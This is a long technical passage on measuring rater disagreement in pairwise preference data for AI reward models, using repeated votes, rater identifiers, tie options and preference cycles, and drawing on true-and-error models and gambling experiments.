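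Graded answers also need assumptions. In the model of Ge and colleagues, where voters make no errors, asking each voter once whether they strongly prefer one item to another can identify the entire distribution of preferences. This requires that "strongly" mean the same utility margin to everyone, that all voters' weights have the same overall size, and that the collector can produce pairs that differ in any direction by a set amount. The result holds for almost every margin. But voters who redrew their weights before each answer would give the same answers overall, and only the assumption that weights are fixed rules them out.

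Anonymous votes can contradict a set of assumptions taken together, as the 70 percent for a over c contradicted identical Bradley–Terry raters. But they cannot confirm the assumption that separates noise from disagreement, because identical raters who redraw their types before each vote would fit the votes just as well. It may well be reasonable to assume there are no such raters, but the reasons must come from outside the votes.

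The limits derived in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* do not depend on assuming Bradley–Terry or that raters have utilities, so a better estimator cannot get around them. The paper treats the work of Chidambaram and colleagues as complementary. An analyst would first establish that some of the disagreement lasts, and could then use choices among several options to learn how that part is structured. In the payments example, the collector could learn whether the noise is $3 or $5 by asking the same raters again.

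## What does asking the same rater twice reveal?

Suppose the collector shows each rater the same pair again some time later. If a rater's two answers are independent, a rater who picks the first item with probability p picks it both times with probability p², picks the second item both times with probability (1 − p)², and changes answer with probability 2p(1 − p). The answers would not be independent if, for example, raters remembered their first answer and repeated it. Averaging over all raters gives the following results for the three populations with a 70 percent vote share.

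| Population | First item both times | Changed answer | Second item both times | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (all at 0.7) | 49% | 42% | 9% | 58% |
| B (70% at 1, 30% at 0) | 70% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| C (80% at 0.8, 20% at 0.3) | 53% | 34% | 13% | 66% |

Single votes from these populations have the same distribution, however many raters vote. Pairs of votes do not.

### Lasting disagreement as a covariance

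The size of the difference has a simple interpretation. Code the votes as +1 and −1 again, and let v be one rater's average vote, which is 2p − 1. The product of the rater's two votes is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Because the two answers are independent for that rater, the expected product is v × v = v². Across all raters, the expected product is therefore the average of v², and each vote has mean μ. So

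Cov(first answer, second answer) = E[v²] − μ² = τ.

The covariance between a rater's two answers exactly equals the lasting disagreement among raters. A rater's inconsistency adds nothing to it, because the random part of one answer is unrelated to the random part of the other. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves this equality without assuming any particular model of choice.

The same result follows from simple counts of disagreements. Two votes coded +1 and −1 differ with probability (1 − expected product)/2. For votes from two different raters, the expected product is μ². For two votes from one rater, it is μ² + τ. So

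- different raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2;
- a rater disagrees with their own earlier answer with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2;
- the difference between these probabilities is τ/2.

At a 70 percent vote share, two different raters disagree 42 percent of the time in all three populations. Raters in A disagree with themselves just as often when asked twice, so τ is 0. Raters in B never do, so τ is 2 × 0.42 = 0.84. Raters in C disagree with themselves 34 percent of the time, so τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.34) = 0.16.

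Since τ is a variance, it can't be negative, so people should agree with themselves at least as often as with strangers. If repeat agreement in a large sample were clearly below 58 percent here, the two answers could not have been independent. Perhaps some raters were deliberately varying their answers.

Repeats do not show how many raters have no preference. A rater with no preference who tosses a coin changes their answer half the time, and so does a rater who is torn between two real preferences. In A and C, the indifferent mass α could still be anything from 0 to 0.6, the same range as before. In B it must be 0, but only if people without a preference choose at random. In the earlier example, 40 percent of raters always picked the longer answer. If they did so twice and the other raters also repeated their votes, the data would look exactly like population B.

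A "no preference" button measures α directly if the raters who have no preference press it. Showing the button both times also shows whether the same people press it each time, and whether those people lean differently from the rest when they do choose. In the simulation in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a rule that used repeats identified pairs on which raters firmly disagreed and needed different answers, but it did not distinguish pairs on which many raters had no preference from those on which raters were merely noisy. A rule that used the button instead of repeats identified missing preferences but did not distinguish noise from firm disagreement. Only a rule that used both kinds of data reliably chose the right action in all three cases.

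### A true preference plus an error rate

Decision-making researchers use repeated votes in a more specific model, the true-and-error model. In its simplest form, each rater truly prefers one of the two items but votes for the other by mistake with probability e, which is less than one half and the same for everyone.

The model began as a way to test a surprising result from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). Participants chose between a bet with a high chance of a modest win and a riskier bet with a larger prize, then later priced each bet separately. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

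To test whether carelessness could explain these reversals, Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled a group in which a fixed share of people truly preferred the safer bet and everyone made random errors, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Error rates below one half can shrink a majority but can't reverse it, so under this model most choices and most prices should favor the same bet. But across the three experiments, 51 to 57 percent of choices favored the safer bet, and only 12 to 39 percent of prices did.

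Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, describes how the model later developed. Some researchers assumed a single error rate for every question. Others let the rate vary from question to question, but then had more unknowns than their data could determine. Birnbaum solved this by asking each question twice in the same session and treating any change of answer as error. Such an error could come from a slip of the finger, or from misreading the question, forgetting part of it or combining the information wrongly.

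Let q be the share of raters who truly prefer the first item. These raters vote for it unless they make an error, and the others vote for it only by error, so

vote share = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e.

That is one equation in two unknowns. With a vote share of 70 percent, q is 70 percent if nobody makes errors, 75 percent if e is 0.1, and 100 percent if e is 0.3. The reversal rate supplies a second equation. Whichever item a rater truly prefers, the two answers differ only if exactly one of them is an error, so

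reversal rate = 2e(1 − e).

Suppose 70 percent of votes go to the first item and 32 percent of raters change their answer. Then e(1 − e) = 0.16, which gives e = 0.2, since the other solution, 0.8, is above one half. Substituting e into the first equation gives q = (0.7 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4), or about 83 percent.

If the model is right, asking each rater twice separates strength of preference from agreement. 83 percent of raters prefer the same item, and each rater picks the item they prefer 80 percent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, that 80 percent corresponds to a score gap of 1.39 for the majority and −1.39 for the rest. A reward model trained on the pooled votes would assign a gap of 0.85, which is not the gap for any rater.

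Birnbaum stresses that a person's two votes can be related even when the errors in them are not. If 63 percent of people truly prefer an option and the error rate is 11 percent, the option gets 60 percent of the votes. If the two votes were unrelated, 36 percent of people would pick it twice. The model predicts 50 percent, because people who truly prefer the option tend to pick it both times. The 14-point difference is another form of the covariance derived above.

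Repeats also help to explain inconsistency between different questions. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018), in *TEMAP2.R*, consider two choices between urns of 100 marbles. In the first, the safer urn has 20 marbles worth $48 and 80 worth $4, and the riskier urn has 10 worth $96 and 90 worth $4. The second raises the value of 80 of the $4 marbles in each urn to $96. Under expected utility theory, this change should not affect anyone's choice, because it is the same for both urns.

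In one invented result, 50 percent of people choose the safer urn both times, 30 percent choose the riskier urn both times, and 20 percent switch. This could mean that 20 percent of people truly violate the theory and nobody makes errors, or that nobody violates the theory and everyone makes errors 11 percent of the time. Asking each question twice can distinguish these explanations. If nobody makes errors, nobody will change their answer to the same question, but with an error rate of 11 percent, about 20 percent of people will.

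If each rater answers the two questions once, there are four possible combinations of answers and so three independent frequencies. That is too few to estimate the seven unknowns in the most general model that Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca consider. If each rater answers both questions twice, there are 16 combinations and 15 independent frequencies, which is enough to estimate the seven unknowns while leaving eight degrees of freedom to test the model.

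### How long does a true preference last?

The same equations apply to one person who answers in many sessions, where q is the share of sessions in which the person truly preferred the first item. Birnbaum therefore distinguishes a group version of the model, where true preferences differ between people, from an individual version, where one person's true preference can change from session to session.

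The time between two questions determines what counts as lasting disagreement, because the covariance measures whatever stays the same between them. Suppose that each day, every rater has a 70 percent chance of preferring the first item and keeps the same preference all day. If the collector asks twice on the same day, nobody changes their answer, and the data look like population B. If the collector asks on two different days, 42 percent of raters change their answer, and the data look like population A.

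### Different error rates

When each rater judges a single pair twice, the true-and-error model makes only one testable prediction, which is that switches from the first item to the second should be as common as switches the other way. But this is true of any population in which each rater's two answers are independent and the rater's probability of choosing each item stays the same. A good fit therefore does not show that all raters have the same error rate.

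In population C, for example, the 80 percent of raters who lean toward the first item vote against their leaning 20 percent of the time, and the others do so 30 percent of the time. A model with a single error rate fits C's data perfectly, with e = 0.22 and q = 85 percent, even though the true share is 80 percent. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca allow the error rate to depend on which item a person truly prefers, which would describe C correctly. But on a single pair, their model has three unknowns, and two votes per rater supply only two independent numbers, the vote share and the reversal rate.

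### What two votes still miss

The probabilities of the possible pairs of answers depend only on the averages of p and p² across raters, which are determined by the mean and variance of p. Any two populations with the same mean and variance therefore produce each pair of answers with the same probability.

In population D, half the raters choose the first item with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. These probabilities have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.04, as in population C, so both populations have a vote share of 70 percent and repeat agreement of 66 percent. But 80 percent of raters in C lean toward the first item, compared with 50 percent in D, where the rest do not lean either way.

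How much has the repeat narrowed the possibilities? With one vote each, anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of raters could lean toward the first item. With repeat agreement of 66 percent, the range is still 50 to 100 percent. The lower limit follows from Cantelli's inequality, which says that the share of raters with p at or below one half is at most

Var(p) / (Var(p) + (m − ½)²) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5.

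Population D reaches this limit. At the other end, 31 percent of raters might always pick the first item while the other 69 percent pick it 57 percent of the time. Everyone would pick the first item more often than not, and the votes would still have the same distribution as in C and D.

Even two votes per rater may not show which item most raters lean toward. Suppose one third of raters never pick the first item and two thirds pick it 75 percent of the time. The first item's vote share is 50 percent, and 25 percent of raters change their answer between votes. If we swap the two items, one third always pick the first item and two thirds pick it 25 percent of the time. The vote share and the reversal rate stay the same, but most raters now lean toward the second item.

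Asking each rater twice distinguishes population A from population B. If repeat agreement is 100 percent, as in B, the share of raters who lean toward the first item equals the vote share. If raters agree with themselves no more often than with others, as in A, they all have the same choice probability. Cases between these extremes remain unclear.

Tian and colleagues illustrate the second extreme with coins. Suppose someone flips each of many coins twice, and the four possible sequences of heads and tails are equally common. Almost all the coins must then be nearly fair, because a mixture of biased coins would give more matching pairs. Even a coin that landed heads twice is probably fair. They applied similar reasoning to Norwegian Kennel Club records of about 8,000 litters of dogs, to study whether the probability p that a puppy is male varies between litters. The estimated averages of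 p and p² were 0.497 and 0.249, close to the 0.5 and 0.25 expected if every puppy had an even chance of being male, so there was no detectable difference between litters.

A rater who picks the same item twice does not necessarily have a firm preference. In population A, all the raters are alike, yet 49 percent pick the first item twice and 9 percent pick the second item twice. An analyst who treated those repeated choices as firm preferences would wrongly conclude that the public is divided.

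### Three votes and more

A third vote can tell C from D, because the average of p³ is 0.415 in C and 0.427 in D. The resulting differences are small:

| Votes for the first item | Population C | Population D |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 41.5% | 42.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 34.5% | 30.9% |
| 1 of 3 | 16.5% | 20.1% |
| 0 of 3 | 7.5% | 6.3% |

The averages of p, p² and p³ are the first three moments of p, and t votes per rater reveal only the first t moments. This is because a rater picks the first item in exactly k of t votes with probability proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(t−k), which expands into powers of p no higher than t.

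An analyst can estimate these moments even though each rater's p remains uncertain. Suppose a rater picks the first item in four of five votes. The five votes form ten pairs, and in six of those pairs both votes are for the first item, so the rater contributes 0.6 to the estimate of the average of p². Tian and colleagues compute all t moments this way, then search for a distribution of p that matches them as closely as possible.

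They prove that, with enough raters, the earth mover's distance between this distribution and the true one is at most about π/t. Together with their lower bound of 1/(4t), this means that the best achievable worst-case error shrinks in proportion to 1/t. With two votes, the upper bound is 1.57, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. With 20 votes, the worst-case error lies between about 0.01 and 0.16.

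A simpler method is to take t votes from each rater, calculate the proportion that favor the first item, and plot a histogram of these proportions. The histogram's error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, so halving the error takes four times as many votes per rater instead of twice as many. Adding raters does not fix this, because each rater's proportion is still based on only t votes.

Matching moments has its own drawback, because high moments are hard to estimate and the number of raters that the guarantee requires grows exponentially with t. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) studies a method that avoids this problem. It chooses the distribution of p that makes the observed votes most probable. The question goes back to the 1960s, when F. M. Lord asked how ability varied among people who had each taken only a short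 test.

With N raters, maximum likelihood has error of order 1/t when t is at most of order log N. This condition is demanding because the natural logarithm of a million is only about 14. For larger t, up to a limit that grows with N, the error is of order 1/√(t log N). Vinayak and colleagues prove that no method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor.

The moment rule also applies to maximum likelihood. Vinayak and colleagues note that many distributions of p can fit the votes equally well. With two votes per rater, C and D have the same likelihood for every possible dataset, so maximum likelihood cannot distinguish them.

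An estimated distribution of choice probabilities can be a small earth mover's distance from the true one and still give the wrong level of agreement. Changing every rater's probability of choosing the first item from 0.51 to 0.49 moves the distribution by only 0.02, but the share of raters who lean toward that item falls from all to none. Agreement is hardest to estimate when many raters have probabilities close to one half, although misjudging which way those raters lean also does the least harm.

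Typical cases may be much easier than the worst case. Tian and colleagues tested their method on 25,156 airline flights, where p was the probability that a given flight would leave at least 15 minutes late. Each flight had at least 50 records, so they could check the results against a good approximation of the true distribution of p. With only six or ten records per flight, the method recovered that distribution very closely.

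## How consistent are people when asked twice, and when do repeats mislead?

Researchers seldom ask people to judge the same pair of AI responses twice, and those who do collect few repeats. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study of answers that draw on a user's personal history, ten participants judged a total of 75 pairs again after three days. They favored the same response both times in 51 pairs (68.0 percent). They did so in 73.9 percent of the pairs where they had first called one response "much better" (34 of 46), and in 58.6 percent of those where they had first called one "slightly better" (17 of 29).

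That 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 75 repeats came from only ten people.

The other 24 answers were not all reversals. Participants could also answer "about the same," and did so in 18 percent of the study's usable judgments. If that answer were equally common among the repeats, only about 14 percent of the repeats would be reversals.

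The researchers trained a reward model that predicted 72.8 percent of strong preferences correctly, which they describe as approaching the raters' 73.9 percent consistency. But a model's accuracy can exceed the raters' consistency. A rater who picks a favorite 85 percent of the time gives the same answer twice only about 74 percent of the time, yet a model that always predicts the favorite is right 85 percent of the time. If raters were instead perfectly consistent on 48 percent of pairs and chose at random on the rest, the best possible accuracy would be 74 percent. The best possible accuracy is therefore between 74 and 85 percent, or higher if some of the changed answers were ties.

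We can't use these repeats to estimate how much of the disagreement between people would persist if they were asked again. That requires comparing how often one rater changes their answer with how often two raters disagree about the same pair. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so no two people saw the same pair.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had several people judge each pair of responses, but for similarity rather than preference. Eight annotators each rated three pairs a second time, with the two responses swapped and at least 12 other items in between. On a five-point scale, they repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No rating changed by more than one point.

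Different annotators came within one point of each other only 78 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the question. If people matched themselves no better than they matched others, all 24 repeats would fall within one point less than 2 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement between annotators therefore seems to reflect differences that lasted at least for a session, unless the annotators remembered their earlier ratings.

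### A full count from choices between gambles

Experiments on gambling provide numbers that the AI studies lack. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, gives complete counts from an experiment he ran with Gutierrez. The 327 participants chose between every pair of five gambles, answering each of the ten questions twice. They changed their answer 16 percent of the time. The rate was 20 to 22 percent for gambles next to each other in riskiness and 7 to 17 percent for gambles further apart.

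Because everyone answered the same questions, the counts also give the lasting disagreement τ, which is twice the difference between the two disagreement rates in this table:

| Gambles | Votes for the safer gamble | Two different people disagree | One person changes answer | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 81% | 31% | 7% | 0.47 |
| 2 and 3 | 68% | 43% | 22% | 0.42 |
| 4 and 5 | 61% | 48% | 21% | 0.54 |

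The vote share for gambles 2 and 3 is close to the 70 percent in the earlier test cases. Their τ of 0.42 is halfway between the τ of 0 in population A, where everyone wavers alike, and the τ of 0.84 in population B, where opinions are fixed. If participants' two answers were independent, the share of variance in votes that comes from lasting disagreement ranges from 48 to 76 percent across the ten pairs.

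That percentage equals Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, when an analyst calculates kappa from many people's repeated votes on one pair. Researchers usually pool several questions instead. For example, *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 evaluation study, calculates a weighted kappa from five duplicated questions. Pooling changes what kappa means. If everyone agrees that one answer is excellent and another is poor, ratings will be highly repeatable even though people do not differ at all.

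In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored sections of 50 research papers twice. The rank correlation between the two rounds was 0.891, but much of that may reflect real differences between the papers.

Birnbaum also found that some participants were much less consistent than others. He split them into a consistent group of 183 people, who changed at most one of their ten answers, and a second group of 144, who changed more. He estimated error rates of 0 to 4 percent for the consistent group and 9 to 32 percent for the other. But sorting people by how many answers they changed exaggerates this difference. If every participant had changed answers at the average rate for each pair, about half would still have landed in the consistent group by chance.

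### Remembered answers and changed minds

Memory can break the assumption that a rater's two answers are independent. If raters repeat their first answer from memory on a fraction r of occasions, whatever their opinion, the covariance between the two answers becomes

τ + r(1 − μ² − τ).

In population A, all members are alike, so the true τ is 0. If raters repeat half of their answers from memory, repeat agreement rises from 58 to 79 percent and measured τ is 0.42, so the population would look half divided to an analyst.

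The same problem affects the gambling data. Suppose all 327 participants had the same chance of choosing gamble 2 over gamble 3, but repeated their first answer from memory 48 percent of the time. The expected counts would then match the observed vote share and reversal rate. We can read the 0.42 as real disagreement only if we have another reason to think memory played little part.

Changes of mind have the opposite effect. In a simple example, 70 percent of raters prefer the first item on any given day, and nobody makes errors. Each day, each rater has a 10 percent chance of drawing a new preference at random, with a 70 percent chance that it favors the first item.

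| Days between answers | Repeat agreement | Measured τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.76 |
| 7 | 78% | 0.40 |
| 30 | 60% | 0.04 |

Which value is useful depends on how long the ratings will be used. We need the value from a short gap to choose an answer to show a user this afternoon, and one from a long gap to build a profile that will be used for a year.

Memory can also make repeated answers agree more often, while changes of mind make them agree less often, so the two effects can cancel out. After three days, some participants in the memory-use study may have recognized their own questions and repeated their earlier answers, while others may have changed their minds. We can't tell from the 68 percent agreement rate how often either happened.

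A drift that affects everyone is easier to detect because it makes switches more common in one direction. In the gambling data, participants switched to the safer gamble 294 times and to the riskier one 233 times. If the switches were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1 percent of the time, but many came from the same people. The shift raised the safer gambles' vote share by only about two points.

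### The dispute over repeated choices

Psychologists have argued about whether one person's repeated choices are independent. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober published an experiment on transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c. Their analysis treated a participant's answers to a repeated question as independent draws with a fixed probability.

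They took precautions to make this plausible. In *Reply*, which Regenwetter co-wrote, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) report that each of 18 participants made 800 choices in one session. These covered 30 pairs of lotteries, each shown 20 times, and 200 distractors meant to interfere with memory. Each lottery's screen position was random, and a pair came back only after at least 24 choices.

Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, reanalyzed ten of the pairs. Between any two rounds, participants changed their answers to 23 percent of the questions on average, with individual rates from 2 to 43 percent. For 15 of the 18 participants, rounds close together were more alike than rounds far apart, which would not be expected if answers were independent and their probabilities fixed.

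Birnbaum then shuffled each participant's answers between rounds thousands of times, to see how much variation to expect if the answers were independent. He ran two tests, one for unusually large differences between some rounds and one for gradual change. Eight participants failed at least one test at the 5 percent level, whereas chance alone would produce about one failure per test. In the clearest case, a participant went against their own most common choice for the pair in 21 of 40 answers in the first four rounds, but in only 15 of 160 after that.

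Cha and colleagues replied with an established test that counts how often a participant's answer changes from one showing of a pair to the next. They ran it 540 times, once for each combination of participant and pair, and only about 3 percent of the results were significant. They also simulated independent answers and found that the false-alarm rates of Birnbaum's tests were unreliable, varying with the underlying choice probabilities and even with which lottery was labeled 1 and which 0.

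Cha and colleagues also objected that Birnbaum had analyzed only one of three sets of lotteries, which were mixed together in one session. When they applied his tests to the other two, no participant failed either test in all three sets. One set offered prizes such as books and film rentals, which should have been the easiest to remember, but it did not produce more failures than the others.

The lack of replication is weaker evidence against drift than it seems. With 20 rounds, these tests can easily miss a real change. A test that detects drift 40 percent of the time would flag the same drifting participant in all three sets only 6 percent of the time. About a quarter of the results from Birnbaum's first test were significant across the three sets, and that test gave too few false alarms in most of the simulations by Cha and colleagues. The established test examines one pair at a time,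 so it may miss a slight drift that affects all the pairs. Some participants probably changed during the session, but the evidence does not show that most changed by much.

Cha and colleagues also dropped the first four rounds, in case participants were still warming up, and the conclusion about transitivity held. This supports the original finding but doesn't show that answers were independent.

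Larger changes can occur between blocks of questions. Birnbaum reports that in his experiments with Bahra, some people reversed their answers to all 20 questions from one block to another. If answers were independent with fixed probabilities, the chance of such a reversal between any two blocks would be at most one in a million. Cha and colleagues objected that these reversals would also rule out a true-and-error model in which each person has one true preference throughout. Birnbaum answered that his model lets true preferences change between blocks. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) had already made that assumption.

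Birnbaum gives an example of why a changed answer may be only an error. Anyone would prefer a 105-gram gold coin to a 100-gram one, but people who may lift each coin only once judge the lighter one to be heavier about 20 percent of the time. The model that Cha and colleagues defend lets the preference itself vary from one choice to the next, for instance because people are unsure what they want. This is plausible for two similar lotteries, and perhaps for two similar chatbot answers, but a reversal alone can't show whether the preference changed or the person made an error.

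### Habits that look like preferences

Lasting disagreement between raters may have little to do with the items, even when each rater's answers are independent and nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 80 percent of raters choose the first item with probability 0.7, while the other 20 percent always pick whatever is on the left. The collector places the first item on the left for a random half of raters, so it gets 66 percent of the votes. The results of asking again depend on where the items appear the second time.

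| Positions on the repeat | Repeat agreement | Measured τ |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 66% | 0.23 |
| Always swapped | 46% | −0.17 |
| Random again | 56% | 0.03 |

If the items keep the same positions when raters vote again, a habit of always picking the left item looks like a firm difference of opinion. Swapping the positions every time overcorrects, because raters with that habit then reverse their vote every time. Randomizing the positions again for the repeat gives the right answer. The remaining 0.03 is a real difference, since some raters lean toward the first item and others have no preference.

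A collector who keeps the items' left-right positions in half the repeats and swaps them in the other half can also measure how many raters always pick the left item. In this example, the first two values of τ differ by 0.40, which is twice the share of raters who do this.

Different readings of the instructions are harder to detect by asking twice, because a rater who reads "helpful" as "thorough" will probably do so again. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. Its own study, in which 10 annotators rated 650 items, found a similar drop of 0.07. If rewording affects judgments, some of the disagreement that persists under one set of instructions may be about what the instructions mean rather than about the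 responses.

Highly consistent raters can still share a bias. *From Citations to Contributions* reports that the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its scores more closely than people did, with a rank correlation of 0.952 between rounds. The paper warns that this does not make the model more accurate, because it may repeat the same bias each time. People who always reward length would also be very consistent.

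### Forced choices by raters with no preference

Repeats cannot show how many raters answer only because the form requires it, but a "no preference" option can.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves this for a model in which forced choices without a preference are fair coin tosses. With the option available, the share of raters who use it is α, the indifferent mass. The share who choose the first item is (1 − α + μ)/2, and the share who choose the second is (1 − α − μ)/2. Subtracting one from the other gives μ, the average vote. The three populations below would all produce a 70 percent vote share if the form forced a choice:

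| Choose the first item | Choose the second item | Say "no preference" |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 55% | 15% | 30% |
| 40% | 0% | 60% |

The "about the same" option also removes the need to guess how people without a preference would have voted. In the memory-use study, under ordinary instructions for using memories, participants preferred the personalized response in 38.7 percent of comparisons, preferred the other response in 41.9 percent, and called the two about the same in 19.4 percent. If participants without a preference had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the personalized response would have won 48.4 percent of comparisons. Its share would have been 58.1 percent if they had all picked it, perhaps because it was longer, and 38.7 percent if they had all picked the other response.

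α has a clear meaning only if people use the "no preference" option in the same way. A hurried rater might choose it to avoid reading two long answers, while a conscientious one might report a preference so faint that others would ignore it. The measured α therefore depends partly on how strong a preference must be before raters report it.

Repeats are still needed when raters have the option, because a single round of votes can't show what produced the split. The 55, 15 and 30 percent could come from three groups with fixed answers, which would make τ 0.54, or from identical raters who each give the three answers in those proportions, which would make τ 0.

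### Designing repeats that measure what they should

Collectors can reduce the effect of memory by hiding earlier answers and putting other items between the two showings. Birnbaum doubts that any particular number of items in between, whether three or 75, guarantees independent answers, and recommends testing for independence. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, advise repeating each question within a session, among many similar ones, in random order and with positions balanced. Choosing positions at random on each showing balances them without the overcorrection described above.

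Their model also shows why it is useful to repeat questions in more than one session. In the model, a person's true preferences can persist for a while and then shift, with random errors on top. In a hypothetical example from Birnbaum, one person answers the same question twice in each of 20 blocks, choosing the first gamble both times in eight blocks and the second both times in the other 12. The two answers within a block always match, so the preference would seem completely firm to an experimenter who ran only one block. Answers from different blocks match only 49 percent of the time.

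With little extra effort, a collector can compare agreement over short and long gaps by asking twice in one session and once more some days later. If a rater's choice probability is stable and the answers are independent, agreement should be the same over both gaps. Lower agreement over the long gap means that the preference or the memory of the first answer has faded.

Varying the items can help separate those two explanations. As Cha and colleagues argued about the books and film rentals, memory should affect distinctive items more than forgettable ones. If agreement falls equally for both, fading memory is a less likely cause. Further repeats cannot distinguish raters who always remember and copy their first answer from raters whose opinions never change, because both produce the same data.

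## What do rater identifiers add when no pair is repeated?

Raters rarely judge the same pair twice, but some datasets, such as Community Alignment, record who cast each vote.

Rater identifiers let an analyst measure the relationship between the outcomes of one person's comparisons. These outcomes are probably related because the same tastes affect them all. When a different person makes each comparison, the outcomes are independent, as Cattelan (2012) explains in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of statistical methods.

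### A floor under lasting disagreement

Let v₁ be a rater's average vote on one pair and v₂ the same rater's average vote on another, with votes coded +1 and −1. If the random parts of the two votes are unrelated, the expected product of the votes is v₁v₂. Across all raters, therefore,

Cov(vote on pair 1, vote on pair 2) = Cov(v₁, v₂).

The covariance between a rater's two answers to the same pair equals τ, the lasting disagreement among raters on that pair. If the answers are to two different pairs, the covariance measures how opinions on one vary with opinions on the other, but it does not directly measure how much raters differ on either.

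It does set a minimum, though. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, which here are τ₁ and τ₂. Writing κ for the covariance,

κ² ≤ τ₁τ₂.

The analyst doesn't know τ₂, but it can't exceed 1 − μ₂², the total variance of votes on the second pair. So

τ₁ ≥ κ² / (1 − μ₂²).

We can compute everything on the right-hand side from linked votes. Suppose the first item gets 70 percent of the votes on each pair, with 60 percent of raters picking the first item both times, 20 percent picking the second item both times, and 10 percent showing each of the two mixed patterns. The product of a rater's two votes is +1 for 80 percent of raters and −1 for the rest, so its average is 0.6. Subtracting μ₁μ₂ = 0.16 gives κ = 0.44, so τ₁ is at least 0.44²/0.84 ≈ 0.23.

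Without rater identifiers, τ₁ could be anything from 0 to 0.84. Identifiers raise the minimum to 0.23, which rules out population A, where all raters are alike. They also raise the minimum rate at which raters would give the same answer if asked again, from 58 to 70 percent.

Both ends of the new range are possible. At the top, nobody changes an answer. At the bottom, raters have fixed opinions on pair 2 but waver on pair 1. On pair 1, raters who chose the first item in pair 2 choose the first item 86 percent of the time, and the others choose it 33 percent of the time. The votes would also fit if raters wavered on pair 2 instead. But the votes rule out a τ of 0.23 on both pairs at once, because the product of τ₁ and τ₂ must be at least 0.44². If the two pairs are equally divisive, τ is at least 0.44 on each.

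Further votes from the same raters can raise the lower bound on τ. An analyst can use each rater's other votes to predict their vote on pair 1. Those votes can't predict the random part of the vote on pair 1, so any variance the predictions explain must come from lasting differences between raters. If they explain half the variance at a 70 percent vote share, τ is at least 0.42. The analyst should test the predictions on raters whose votes weren't used to fit the model, because a flexible model can seem to predict pure noise in its training data.

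### Quirks that look like noise

A rater can have a lasting opinion about one pair that doesn't help predict her votes on other pairs. For example, she might always choose one travel answer over another because it mentions her home town.

In an extreme case, every rater has a separate quirk of this kind on every pair, and 70 percent of the quirks favor the first item. The linked votes then have exactly the same distribution as in a second population, where everyone wavers with a choice probability of 0.7 on every pair. But τ is 0.84 on every pair in the first population and 0 in the second, so a covariance of zero is not evidence that raters agree.

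Links can never lower the ceiling either. If no rater sees the same pair twice, any set of votes fits perfectly with the assumption that each rater would always answer a given pair the same way. Linked votes therefore can't prove that anyone wavers.

Even the floor depends on the assumption that the random parts of a rater's votes are unrelated. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, warn that one comparison can influence the next if overlapping pairs appear in a fixed order, and recommend randomizing the order. Randomizing doesn't remove the effect of a rater's mood. A rater in a hurry may prefer short answers all afternoon and long ones the next day, which makes votes within the afternoon covary. To measure disagreement that lasts longer than a mood, the analyst can calculate covariances only between votes from different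 days.

### Cycles

A rater who compares every pair among three items can also produce a cycle by picking a over b, b over c and c over a. No ranking of the items is consistent with all three votes.

Suppose again that a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with 70 percent of the votes. If every vote is an independent draw with these probabilities, a rater picks a over b, b over c and c over a with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. The reverse cycle has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063, so 21 percent of raters produce a cycle, compared with none in the earlier population of two camps with fixed rankings.

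Cycles therefore distinguish populations whose anonymous votes were identical:

| Source of the votes | a over b | b over c | a over c | Raters with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical raters who redraw a ranking for each vote | 70% | 70% | 70% | 21% |
| Two camps with fixed rankings | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Identical Bradley–Terry raters | 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 15% |
| Four camps with fixed rankings | 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 0% |

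The direction of the cycles is also informative. Shirali and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry rater is equally likely to produce a cycle in either direction, here about 7.6 percent each way. Both directions should therefore be equally common across a population of such raters, even if their scores differ, and we can test this when votes are linked by rater. The raters who redraw their rankings fail this test, with 14.7 percent cycling one way and 6.3 percent the other.

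### One coefficient for consistency and another for agreement

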